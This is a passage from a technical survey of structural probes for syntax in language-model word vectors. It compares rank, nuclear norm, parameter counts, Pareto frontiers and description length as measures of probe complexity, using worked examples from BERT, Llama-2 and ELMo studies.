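This matters for the plateaus because d can be the number of rows in the probe. Suppose a model spread random link vectors evenly over all 768 of its dimensions. Any 64 of those dimensions, suitably rescaled, would give the accuracy listed for d = 64. UUAS would level off between 32 and 64 dimensions even though the syntax filled all 768.

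The calculation is idealized. Real word vectors contain much besides syntax, and a useful probe's rows must avoid that other information, as B's did with the third number in the toy model. This could raise the required rank or make some directions much better than others. Even so, a plateau at rank 64 might appear without any small syntactic subspace.

### Sentence length and tree shape

Hewitt and Manning average the distance correlation over sentences of 5 to 50 words, so no tree in that average needs more than 49 dimensions. On a grid that doubles at each step, the first rank that provides 49 dimensions is 64, the lower of the two ranks they report. Any gain between 64 and 128 must have another cause, such as having to fit many sentences with one matrix. Their published sweep also uses UUAS, for which a single tree needs far fewer than 49 dimensions.

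The sweep on program code is harder to explain by the size of individual trees. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues represent a tree's shape using only the distances between neighbouring tokens. Points on a line can reproduce any list of these distances, so the shape of a single tree needs only one dimension, yet their scores peaked at 64 to 128 dimensions. They also predict the labels of the tree's nodes from the same subspace, and one matrix has to work for every snippet in a language. Either requirement could raise the rank well above what a single tree needs.

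If the trees set the plateau, its rank should change with sentence length and tree shape. One could test this by grouping a treebank's sentences by length and running a separate sweep on each group, with the same number of word pairs in each. A sentence of 5 to 10 words needs at most 9 dimensions. If the model reuses directions efficiently, a sweep that doubles the rank at each step should plateau at rank 16 or below for these sentences, and at rank 64 or below for sentences of 40 to 50 words. If the short sentences plateaued at 64, the size of individual trees could not explain it.

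In their 2025 analysis, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes are less accurate on links between distant words and on links deep in the tree. Long sentences would therefore tend to score lower at every rank, wherever their curves level off, so comparing scores at a fixed rank would not be enough. The margin that defines the plateau should be a share of each group's best score, so that a lower maximum score isn't mistaken for an earlier plateau.

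The effect of sentence length should be clearest in the distance correlation on flat, star-like trees, and weak on chain-like ones. It could be weak for UUAS in general, because with random directions the chance of a local mistake does not depend on sentence length. A plateau that did not shift with length would therefore rule out single trees as the cause, but not the random-direction account. One could test that account without a language model by giving a treebank's trees random 768-dimensional link vectors, adding noise, and running the usual sweep.

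Two annotation schemes allow a comparison of tree shapes on the same sentences and word vectors. In *went to the store*, Universal Dependencies links *store* to each of the other three words, forming a star, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies forms the chain *went*–*to*–*store*–*the*. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports that a 2020 study found BERT and ELMo did better on Universal Dependencies in most languages, but that result concerns accuracy, not the rank required.

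Another option is to change the probe's target. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) fitted probes to dependency trees, a tree of word meanings, the positions of words in the sentence and randomly generated trees. Word positions form a chain, so they should need very few dimensions, fewer than dependency trees need at the same layer.

No published sweep appears to separate its results by sentence length or parse tree shape. The closest evidence comes from the sweep on Llama-3.1, which tested variables ordered by size. These also form a chain, and their relation score peaked at rank 2.

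## Rank, nuclear norm and parameter count as measures of complexity

The sweeps described so far measure a probe's complexity by its rank, the number of nonzero singular values of its matrix. Researchers also use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of those singular values, and the number of free parameters. One probe can be simpler than another by one of these measures and more complex by a different one, so a finding that "a simple probe is enough" depends on the measure as well as the model.

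### Counting singular values or adding them up

*Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2008) defines the nuclear norm ‖X‖∗ of a matrix X as the sum of its singular values. The Frobenius norm ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values.

The matrices B and A = BᵀB in a distance probe have the same rank. If Bx = 0 for some vector x, then Ax = BᵀBx = 0. Conversely, if Ax = 0, then ‖Bx‖² = xᵀAx = 0, so Bx = 0. B and A therefore map the same vectors to zero, which means they have the same null space. A matrix's rank is its number of columns minus the dimension of its null space, and both matrices have m columns, so their ranks are equal.

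Their nuclear norms usually differ. Any B can be written as UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and D has the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then A = V DᵀD Vᵀ, because UᵀU cancels, and the singular values of A are the squares of those of B. It follows that

‖A‖∗ = Σᵢ σᵢ² = ‖B‖_F²

while ‖B‖∗ = Σᵢ σᵢ.

To see how rank and nuclear norm can disagree, take two probes, P and Q, with 4 × 4 metric matrices:

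| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of A | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Rank | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear norm of A | 6 | 4.3 |
| Nuclear norm divided by largest singular value | 2 | 1.075 |

P is simpler by rank, but Q is simpler by nuclear norm. Rank counts Q's three small singular values in full, although they barely affect any distance. The nuclear norm weights each direction by how much the probe stretches it, so P's second strong direction adds 3 and Q's three weak ones add 0.3 in total. If the numbers in the first row were the singular values of B instead, the order would be the same, because the nuclear norm of A would be 18 for P and 16.03 for Q.

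The last row of the table is a lower bound on the rank. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and none of them exceeds σ₁, so at least ‖X‖∗/σ₁ of them must be nonzero. If the largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm can't exceed the rank. On that set of matrices, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank, according to a theorem that Recht and colleagues cite. This is why researchers use it as a stand-in for rank. Without a cap on the largest singular value, the nuclear norm can be far above or below the rank.

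Each predicted distance is a linear function of A, so the probe's loss is convex in A. It stays convex with a nuclear-norm penalty, so any local minimum is a global one. A rank limit makes the problem non-convex, since the average of two matrices of rank 1 can have rank 2. Recht and colleagues note that finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

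"The nuclear norm of the probe" can also mean the norm of B or of A, and the two can rank probes differently. A B with singular values 2 and 2 has a larger nuclear norm than one with 3 and 0.5 (4 versus 3.5), but its A has a smaller nuclear norm (8 versus 9.25).

### Weight decay on B

Weight decay is a standard training technique that discourages large weights. In its simplest form, it adds λ‖B‖_F² to the loss, where λ sets the strength. By the identity above, this equals λ‖A‖∗. Anyone who trains a distance probe with this kind of weight decay is therefore applying a nuclear-norm penalty to its metric matrix. (Some optimizers shrink the weights in a separate step instead, with a similar but not identical effect.)

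This penalty can remove a direction completely. A direction with singular value σ in B changes the predicted distances in proportion to σ², and weight decay adds λσ² to the loss. If the direction's improvement in fit reduces the loss by less than λσ², the best value of σ is zero.

A more general version of the identity applies to attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each word draws on the others. Attention uses products of two trained matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that the nuclear norm of such a product is at most half the sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms. In a distance probe, both factors are B, and the bound becomes an equality. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the default strength of weight decay left attention matrices near full rank, although stronger weight decay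 lowered their rank.

Training may favour a small nuclear norm even without a penalty. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) cites a proof that, in one-layer attention, training the two factors separately implicitly minimizes the nuclear norm of their product. A is also a product of trained factors, so something similar may happen in a distance probe, though the proof doesn't cover that case. If so, a low rank in a fitted probe would partly reflect the training method.

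In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) used both a rank limit and a nuclear-norm penalty to simplify probes that classify words and grammatical links. They point out that a rank limit caps what a probe can represent, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty leaves its capacity unchanged but biases training towards some solutions. They also warn that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher will find.

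The same paper wrongly equates a Gaussian prior on the classifier's weights, which assumes that they follow a bell curve around zero, with a penalty on their squared nuclear norm. The prior corresponds to a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm. For singular values of 3 and 3, the squared Frobenius norm is 18 and the squared nuclear norm is 36. In a distance probe, however, a Gaussian prior on B corresponds to a penalty on the nuclear norm of A.

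### Rescaling the word vectors

Suppose we replace every word vector h with Ch, where C is an invertible matrix. The probe BC⁻¹ predicts the same distances from the new vectors as B did from the old ones, because C⁻¹ undoes the change. BC⁻¹ has the same rank as B, so the best achievable score at each rank limit stays the same, although in practice gradient descent may work better on one set of vectors than on the other.

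The nuclear norm does depend on C. If every vector becomes c times as long, A and its nuclear norm must shrink by a factor of c² to keep the distances the same. In the four-word example, A has singular values 1, 1 and 0 and a nuclear norm of 2. If all the word vectors were ten times longer, an equivalent probe would still have rank 2, but its nuclear norm would be 0.02.

This makes it risky to compare nuclear norms across layers or models. If one layer's vectors were the same as another's but twice as long, its probe would have a quarter of the nuclear norm, even though both layers would represent syntax in the same way.

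The experiments in *Pareto Probing* raise a similar problem. One baseline gave each word type its own vector, regardless of context. Pimentel and colleagues trained these vectors together with the probe but kept BERT's vectors fixed. Training could therefore lengthen the baseline's vectors and shrink the probe's weights to match, which would lower the nuclear norm without changing any prediction. The baseline did surprisingly well against BERT at low nuclear norms. The trend was similar with a rank limit, and rescaling doesn't change rank, so scale isn't the whole explanation.

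One remedy is to standardize the vectors before applying the probe, as Chen and Chin do for their 13 models. Standardizing normally means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes differences in overall length. But the result still depends on the coordinate axes, because rotating the space before standardizing would give different vectors.

Whitening goes further, by applying a linear map after which the vectors vary equally in every direction. Two sets of vectors related by an invertible matrix differ only by a rotation once both are whitened, and a rotation leaves the nuclear norm unchanged. Unfortunately, whitening also makes the nuclear norm nearly useless as a measure of complexity. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the word vectors around their sentence's mean, averaged over sentences. The whitened metric matrix is Σ^½ A Σ^½, and its nuclear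 norm is

tr(AΣ) = ½ × the average predicted distance between two words drawn at random from the same sentence

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A probe that fits well will have an average predicted distance close to the true average, whatever its rank. The whitened nuclear norm would then be about the same for a good probe of rank 30 as for a good probe of rank 300.

The same formula helps interpret the nuclear norm without whitening. Suppose the average distance is 4 and the word vectors have the same variance s along every direction the probe uses. Then ‖A‖∗ = 2/s, regardless of the number of directions. A probe that uses 64 directions with a variance of 10 has a nuclear norm of 0.2, while a probe that uses two directions with a variance of 1 has a nuclear norm of 2. A low nuclear norm is therefore evidence that the tree can be read from directions in which the vectors vary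 a lot, which is a different property from using few dimensions.

### Free parameters

A probe with k rows has km entries, but some of them are redundant, because rotating the k outputs doesn't affect the distances. A rotation in k dimensions has k(k − 1)/2 free parameters, which leaves

km − k(k − 1)/2

for the probe. Luo, Li and Zhang (2021), in *On Geometric Connections of Embedded and Quotient Geometries*, give the same expression for the dimension of the set of metric matrices of rank k.

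| Probe | Entries in B | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, rank 64 | 49,152 | 47,136 |
| BERT-base, rank 128 | 98,304 | 90,176 |
| BERT-base, full rank (768) | 589,824 | 295,296 |
| BERT-large, full rank (1,024) | 1,048,576 | 524,800 |
| Llama-2-7B, rank 64 | 262,144 | 260,128 |
| Llama-2-7B, rank 128 | 524,288 | 516,160 |

Despite its low rank, the probe at the peak of the Llama-2 sweep has 75% more free parameters than a full-rank probe on BERT-base and nearly as many as a full-rank probe on BERT-large. Chen and Chin's probes all have the same rank, but those on wider models have more parameters.

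Each added row brings fewer free parameters than the one before. In BERT-base, going from rank 64 to 128 adds 43,040 parameters, while going from 704 to 768 adds only 2,080. Rank 64 is 8% of BERT-base's width, but a rank-64 probe has 16% of the parameters of a full-rank probe, and a rank-128 probe has 31%. The familiar plateau at rank 64 or 128 would therefore begin further to the right if the horizontal axis showed parameter count.

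The parameter count is most useful for judging how much training data a probe needs. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017) predicts that the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to rank times width. The 11,827 sentences that Diego-Simón and colleagues used for Llama-2 contain roughly 170,000 links, given the corpus average of about 15 words per sentence. At rank 128, the probe has about three free parameters per link. Training also uses the distances between words that aren't linked, but these follow from the links, so they add less information than their number suggests. This supports the earlier explanation that overfitting causes the decline beyond rank 128.

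However, two probes with the same parameter count can overfit to different degrees. Verma and Branson (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Mahalanobis Distance Metrics*, prove that without assumptions about the data, the number of examples needed grows with the width of the vectors. They also show that penalizing the norm of the learned metric can reduce this dependence when the data have a simpler structure. *Compressive Mahalanobis Metric Learning Adapts to Intrinsic Dimension* (2023) describes a closely related classifier whose error adapts to the effective rank of the data, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably, when the nuclear norm is limited but not when the Frobenius norm is limited instead.

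The matrix in that classifier corresponds to A, so ordinary weight decay on B corresponds to a nuclear norm penalty, the version that adapts. A wide probe trained with weight decay might so overfit less than expected from its parameter count. If so, rerunning the Llama-2 sweep with stronger weight decay should flatten the decline after rank 128 or move the peak to a higher rank.

### A probe that selects its own dimensions

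A rank sweep fixes the number of dimensions before training. Limisiewicz and Mareček developed an alternative in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They start from B = UDVᵀ and drop U, which has no effect on the distances. The remaining parts are a rotation Vᵀ and a scaling vector d, which has one weight for each dimension of the rotated space:

predicted distance = ‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

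where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A dimension with a weight of zero has no effect, so the number of nonzero weights is the probe's rank. A term in the loss keeps V close to an exact rotation.

This probe can represent the same distances as an ordinary square B. For BERT-large, the rotation has 523,776 free parameters and the scaling vector has 1,024, for the total of 524,800 in the table above. The paper describes the new probe as having fewer degrees of freedom than the ordinary one, but for a single task this is true only if one counts the redundant entries of B. The two probes also performed almost identically on the English Web Treebank, with distance correlations of .842 for the new probe and .843 for the ordinary one, and best UUAS of 82.47 and 82.29 respectively. Training only the scaling vector, without a rotation, gave a correlation of .513, so BERT's original coordinates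 are a poor basis for selecting syntactic dimensions.

Most of the scaling weights fell to practically zero during training, although there was no penalty for large weights. Limisiewicz and Mareček treated weights below 10⁻⁴ as zero, and almost any cutoff between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³ would have given the same count. The form of the probe may explain this. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the weight, so a harmful weight would keep shrinking by a fraction of its size under plain gradient descent. A tiny weight would also recover very slowly, even if it later became useful. The clear gap between zero and nonzero weights could therefore come from the training, and it does not show that the model itself has a sharp boundary.

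To reduce the number of dimensions further, they added a penalty λ(|d₁| + |d₂| + …). When V is an exact rotation, the absolute values of these weights are the singular values of the probe's matrix B, so their sum is the nuclear norm of B. This penalty shrinks small weights more strongly than weight decay does. Near zero, a weight's benefit to the fit is proportional to its square, but the penalty is proportional to its absolute value, so the penalty exceeds the benefit for any small enough weight.

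The table gives the number of dimensions selected by separate probes for each of the four structures mentioned earlier, with the distance correlation in brackets. The word-meaning distances are between nouns or between verbs in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts.

| Penalty λ | Dependency trees | Word meanings | Word positions | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 (.842) | 263 (.805) | 98 (.979) | 399 (.222) |
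| 0.005 | 76 (.835) | 92 (.792) | 38 (.978) | 116 (.208) |
| 0.05 | 21 (.784) | 60 (.756) | 14 (.975) | 20 (.163) |
| 0.1 | 14 (.746) | 52 (.737) | 11 (.970) | 13 (.155) |

The correlations for random trees come from the training sentences, and the others from new sentences.

The random trees are the best reason not to treat these counts as the size of something in BERT. BERT can't have stored trees that the researchers generated at random, yet the probe for them used more dimensions than any other. Limisiewicz and Mareček explain that memorizing takes a lot of capacity. Some of the 189 dimensions for dependency trees may also be used for memorizing. With the two strongest penalties, the counts for dependency trees and random trees are almost equal (21 and 20, then 14 and 13), and only the correlations distinguish real syntax from noise.

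The tree-depth probes also show how misleading the unpenalized count can be. Without a penalty, the probe selected 137 dimensions and reached a correlation of .858. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions fell to 26, 2 and finally 1, where the correlation was still .822.

In another experiment, all the tasks shared one rotation, and each had its own scaling vector. At layer 16, the dependency-distance probe selected 126 dimensions and reached a correlation of .832. The separate probe with the weakest penalty did slightly better with 76. The probe for word positions selected 70 dimensions at that layer, which agrees with the expectation that a chain needs fewer dimensions than a parse tree.

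The shared rotation also showed which dimensions the tasks had in common. Of the 126 dimensions for dependency distance, 48 were also among the 62 for dependency depth, 23 were among the 70 for word position, and none were among the 131 for distances between word meanings. Random sets of 126 and 131 dimensions out of 1,024 would share about 16, so this separation is probably a real feature of that layer. It almost disappeared in BERT's last layer. For random trees, the overlap was 30, close to the 32 expected by chance.

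### Whether there is a true rank

The correlation fell each time the penalty increased. Even the first drop, from .842 to .835, is large compared with the standard deviation of about .001 over six training runs. If BERT kept all its information about dependency distance in a fixed number of dimensions, a growing penalty should first remove the surplus dimensions, and the correlation would stay level until fewer than that number remained. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends, as a plateau rank does, on how much loss in correlation is allowed. Among these four probes, the smallest within .01 of the best correlation has 76 dimensions, the smallest within .06 has 21, and the smallest within .10 has 14.

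Four points are too few to rule out a sharper drop between 76 and 21 dimensions. The penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, which may distort the order of the distances, so 21 dimensions might be able to score above .784. Refitting the selected dimensions without the penalty would show how much of the decline comes from this shrinkage.

The selected dimensions also differ in importance. When Limisiewicz and Mareček removed a random half of the 189 without retraining, the correlation fell to .741. The more than 90 remaining dimensions thus did slightly worse than the probe trained to use only 14, which reached .746. One would also expect such a gradual decline from the geometry of trees.

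## Accuracy–complexity frontiers and the area under them

A plateau rank depends on how much accuracy one is willing to give up. An accuracy–complexity frontier shows the best accuracy at each level of complexity, so that decision can be made later. Pimentel and colleagues introduced these frontiers to probing and proposed summarizing each one by the area under it. The area makes models easier to compare, but it also depends on several choices unrelated to the models.

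### From many probes to one frontier

To build a frontier, a researcher picks a task and one kind of word vector, such as BERT's, and trains many probes on the same data with different limits or penalties. The researcher measures each probe's accuracy on new sentences and its complexity, which can be its rank, its nuclear norm or any other measure that applies to all the probes. The researcher then discards every dominated probe, meaning one that another probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. The rest form the frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

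A rank sweep is almost a frontier already. In the Llama-2 sweep, where accuracy peaked at about 128 rows, the larger probes would drop out of the frontier because the 128-row probe is both simpler and more accurate. A frontier can level off but never fall, so it does not show a decline in accuracy that points to overfitting.

Between two neighbouring probes, the frontier stays at the simpler one's accuracy, which makes it a staircase. The area under the staircase, up to a chosen maximum complexity, is the hypervolume. (The name comes from problems with more than two objectives.)

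Pimentel and colleagues began with two labelling tasks. In one, the probe sees a single word's vector and names its part of speech. In the other, it sees the vectors of two linked words and names their grammatical relation, so it never has to find the link. The data came from treebanks of Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They compared multilingual BERT with three kinds of vector that ignore context:

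- fastText, which builds a fixed vector for each word from the character sequences in it
- "one-hot" vectors, one for each word type, which the researchers trained together with the probe
- fixed random vectors, again one for each word type

For English, they added ALBERT and RoBERTa, two successors of BERT. For each combination of language, vectors and task, they trained 50 linear probes with nuclear-norm penalties of different strengths, 50 linear probes with a rank limit, and 50 networks with up to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units.

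The linear probes in this study are classifiers whose matrix has one row per label. Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags, so a part-of-speech probe has rank at most 17. The study's ranks are therefore not comparable with the 64 or 128 rows of a distance probe.

A frontier also tends to include probes that scored well by chance. If 50 equally good probes vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of them will score about 1.1 points above their average. Training more probes can only raise the frontier, so two frontiers are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of probes, as they do in this study.

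### What the area depends on

Suppose one probe on vectors X has a complexity of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.6, another probe on X has a complexity of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7, and a single probe on vectors Y has a complexity of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.8. Up to a complexity of 1, the area under the frontier is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 for X and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for Y.

| | Vectors X | Vectors Y |
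|---|---|---|
| Area up to complexity 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Area up to complexity 2 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Area up to complexity 1, counting only accuracy above 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

X has a larger area under its frontier than Y when the maximum complexity is 1 but a smaller one when it is 2, although the probes are the same. The order flips at 1.2. Each frontier continues as a flat line after its last probe, so a higher maximum gives more weight to the best accuracy and less to how little complexity the probes need to reach it. The order also depends on the lower bound on accuracy. If guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and only the area above that level counts, Y has the larger area even with a maximum of 1.

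Rank has a natural maximum but the nuclear norm does not, so Pimentel and colleagues set the norm's maximum at 400 for the labelling tasks and 700 for parsing. They then divided each area by the maximum to put it between 0 and 1. They advise against reporting the area without the curve.

Even with a natural maximum rank, the area can be a poor guide to where a curve levels off. Suppose three models have 768 dimensions and no probes below rank 32. The first has a UUAS of 80 from rank 32 on. The second stays at 60 from rank 32 until rank 128, where it reaches 80. The third has 77.4 from rank 32 on. Divided by 768, their areas are 76.7, 74.2 and 74.2, so the second and third models tie even though they level off at ranks 128 and 32. On a logarithmic axis starting at 32, these two would get 71.3 and 77.4. A logarithmic axis, or a maximum well below the full width, is therefore better when low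 ranks matter.

### Part-of-speech labels and word identity

At the lowest nuclear norms, one-hot vectors beat BERT in all five languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to how often the label can be guessed from the word alone. A dictionary that assigns each word its most common part-of-speech tag in the training data, and unknown words the most common tag overall, is right for between 72% (Marathi) and 87% (Finnish) of words. A similar dictionary for grammatical relations is right for 58% to 68%. BERT's vectors also encode the word's identity, but with much other information, and a very simple probe may not be able to separate it out.

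The comparison at low complexity is also uneven, because the one-hot vectors can adapt to the probe. Suppose the probe's weights for the 17 tags point in 17 evenly spaced directions around a circle, and each word's vector points in the direction of its usual tag. The probe can then give every word its usual tag with a matrix of rank 2. Nearly all the information is in the trained word vectors, and the probe's rank does not count them. BERT's vectors are frozen, so its probe has to find directions that already separate the tags.

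Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors dominated BERT on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at every nuclear norm. Readers can check this claim against the areas they report. The area measure is strictly monotonic, as the reference page *Hypervolume Indicator* explains, so a frontier that dominates another must also have the larger area.

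| Area, part-of-speech labelling | Basque | Finnish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm: BERT | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Nuclear norm: fastText | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Nuclear norm: one-hot | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Rank: BERT | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Rank: fastText | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Rank: one-hot | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

One-hot vectors have a smaller area than BERT in all three languages, so they did not dominate it alone. The claim of dominance can be true only for fastText alone, or for the better of fastText and one-hot at each complexity. When complexity is measured by rank, BERT moves ahead of fastText in Basque and Finnish. The choice of complexity measure therefore affects whether BERT's vectors or fastText's are better for tagging these two languages.

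The Turkish result is more robust, and a different method supports it. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) compared vectors by their Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe assigns to the correct labels when averaged over all the weights it might have had before training. A very flexible probe spreads this probability over many possible labellings, so this measure automatically penalizes complexity. FastText beat multilingual BERT on every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues think this is because Turkish builds words from many endings, which suits vectors made from pieces of words. But BERT was better at identifying grammatical relations in all six languages tested.

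Immer and colleagues present their method as an improvement on the hypervolume because it needs no separate complexity measure. But it needs a prior, the distribution of weights before training, and the choice of prior can affect the result just as the choice of complexity measure can. They reduce this problem by choosing the best probe for each kind of vector from linear and nonlinear probes with many strengths of weight decay.

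### Complexity as the ability to memorize

Rank and nuclear norm apply to a single matrix, so they cannot be used to compare a linear probe with a network of several layers. Pimentel and colleagues therefore also measured complexity by how well a probe can memorize. They shuffled the labels across the training words, trained the same architecture on the shuffled data, and used its training accuracy as the measure of complexity. In a stricter version, they shuffled the words as well.

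This measure depends on the vectors as well as the architecture. FastText gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, so a probe trained on it can't memorize two different shuffled tags for the same word. BERT gives each occurrence its own vector, so the same architecture can count as simpler on fastText than on BERT.

On the labelling tasks, probes with little capacity to memorize were about as accurate as those with a lot. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy to show what BERT adds, and turned to full dependency parsing.

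Their parser passes each word's vector through two small networks. One produces a vector uᵢ for the word as a possible head, and the other a vector vⱼ for the word as a dependent. The score for word i being the head of word j is

uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

and a softmax turns the scores of all candidate heads into probabilities. This is a reduced form of the biaffine parser by Dozat and Manning, without the recurrent layer that would let it combine information from different words. Accuracy is the share of words that get the right head. To measure memorization, the researchers permuted the heads within each sentence, which usually destroys the tree, and trained the parser on the result.

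| Area, parsing | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In English, BERT's area is 0.17 larger than fastText's here, compared with 0.04 for part-of-speech labels and 0.11 for relations under the same measure of complexity. FastText is barely better than random vectors, so most of its area in English probably comes from telling words apart.

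Marathi is the exception, with fastText slightly ahead of BERT and low areas for all representations. Its treebank has fewer than 500 sentences, which gives a probe little data for learning to parse. Even a modest network can memorize the shuffled heads of so few sentences, so it counts as complex. The low areas may therefore reflect the size of the treebank more than any property of the vectors.

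One-hot vectors come last in every language, although they did best at low nuclear norms on both parsing and labelling. Because they are trainable, they help the parser memorize, and this measure counts memorization as complexity, while the probe's nuclear norm does not.

These parsing frontiers are good evidence that BERT's vectors contain usable syntax beyond word identity, but they are not evidence about a plateau rank. The biaffine parser has nonlinear layers and treats heads and dependents differently, and the horizontal axis measures its ability to memorize, not the rank of a distance probe.

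Pimentel and colleagues also criticize Hewitt and Manning's rank sweep for leaving out simple baselines such as one-hot vectors. A fixed random vector for each word type would be another easy baseline to add. If accuracy with these vectors levelled off at the same rank as with BERT, but at a lower value, that rank would have little to do with what BERT learned about context.

### Description length

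Description length avoids having two axes by measuring accuracy and complexity in the same unit, bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the word vectors x₁, …, xₙ but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe p helps, because an efficient code spends few bits on labels that the probe considers likely. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total is

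L = L(probe) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A bad probe makes the second term large, and a complicated one makes the first term large.

Sending every weight to many decimal places would waste bits, so Voita and Titov's variational code sends a distribution over the weights, which takes few bits for weights whose exact value hardly matters. Their online code doesn't send the weights. Alice sends Bob the first 0.1% of the labels with a fixed-length code, both train the same probe on them, and Alice uses that probe to encode the labels up to the first 0.2%. They retrain and repeat with larger and larger portions until Bob has all the labels. The total code length is short if the probe learns from few examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that this total depends on the learning algorithm but contains no explicit penalty for model complexity.

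Description length can separate cases that accuracy alone does not. Voita and Titov trained a probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors to predict real part-of-speech tags, and another to predict tags that they had assigned to word types at random. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the variational code was also longer, at 267 kilobits against 163 for the real ones. Both probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Training pruned these to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

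A second experiment compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random matrices in the layers above. For naming the relation between two linked words, the variational code needed 158 kilobits with the context-free vectors, 103 with the first random layer and 80 with the first trained layer. The random layer therefore achieved about 70% of the trained layer's reduction in code length. Voita and Titov emphasize compression ratios, by which the random layer achieved a little over half of the trained layer's gain on this task.

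Pimentel and colleagues connect their nuclear-norm penalty to description length by treating it as the length of the message needed to send the probe. Their formula for this length, equation 5, confuses the squared nuclear norm with the squared Frobenius norm, as described earlier. The mistake doesn't affect the reported areas, because they trained the probes with the plain nuclear norm as the penalty. A prior on the probe's matrix W proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖∗) would produce exactly that penalty, so the connection to description length still holds under that prior.

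One could measure a distance probe in bits, even though it predicts numbers rather than labels. Each possible tree would get a probability proportional to e^(−D), where D is the total predicted distance along its links, so the minimum spanning tree would be the most probable. The matrix-tree theorem gives the sum over all trees as a determinant, which makes the probabilities easy to compute. Without any probe, the undirected tree of a 20-word sentence takes about 78 bits to specify, because there are 20¹⁸ possible trees.

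One could then choose the rank with the shortest total code, without setting a margin, but that rank would depend on the size of the treebank. A common approximation adds ½ log₂ N bits to the code for each free parameter, where N is the number of observations. Voita and Titov count 950,028 words in 39,832 training sentences of the Penn Treebank, which makes about 910,000 links. Going from rank 64 to 128 in BERT-base adds 43,040 free parameters, so the larger probe would have to save about 0.47 bits per link to make the total code shorter. With a tenth of the data, it would have to save 3.9 bits per link, which is nearly all the bits needed to encode a link without a probe. The best rank for the same model could thus be 128 on the full treebank and 64 on a part of it.

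### Subnetworks counted in bits

A probe can also remove parts of the model instead of adding to it. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) set some of BERT-base's weights to zero to find subnetworks that could tag or parse. Training decides which weights to keep, and each such decision adds one bit to the probe's complexity. They compared these probes with a conventional probe that had one hidden layer, whose rank they limited to values from 1 to 768.

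They varied the complexity of the subnetwork probe by grouping weights. BERT-base has 72 blocks of 768 × 768 weights in its layers. Keeping or dropping whole blocks takes 72 bits, and deciding separately for each neuron takes 55,296. At 72 bits, the subnetwork probe was still accurate on part-of-speech tags and dependencies, whereas the conventional probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. The subnetwork probe's frontier dominated the conventional probe's on all the tasks.

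Probes that decided neuron by neuron also did well in a comparison with random weights. The scores are labelled attachment scores for dependency parsing:

| Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| One hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |

The subnetwork probe scores 10 points higher on the trained model and about the same or lower on the random ones, so its advantage does not come from learning the task on its own.

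*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds how much accuracy a probe can gain by memorizing balanced yes-or-no labels. If the probe's parameters carry at most P bits, memorizing can raise its expected accuracy on N training labels above 50% by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N). Working out the constant gives a gain of at most 5 percentage points for 72 bits and 10,000 labels.

However, the 72 bits cover only the choice of blocks. Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of the subnetwork. The classifier has about 13,000 weights for 17 part-of-speech tags, and for parsing it was a biaffine parser. The conventional probe had the same classifier on top, so the comparison is fair, but neither bit count covers everything they trained.

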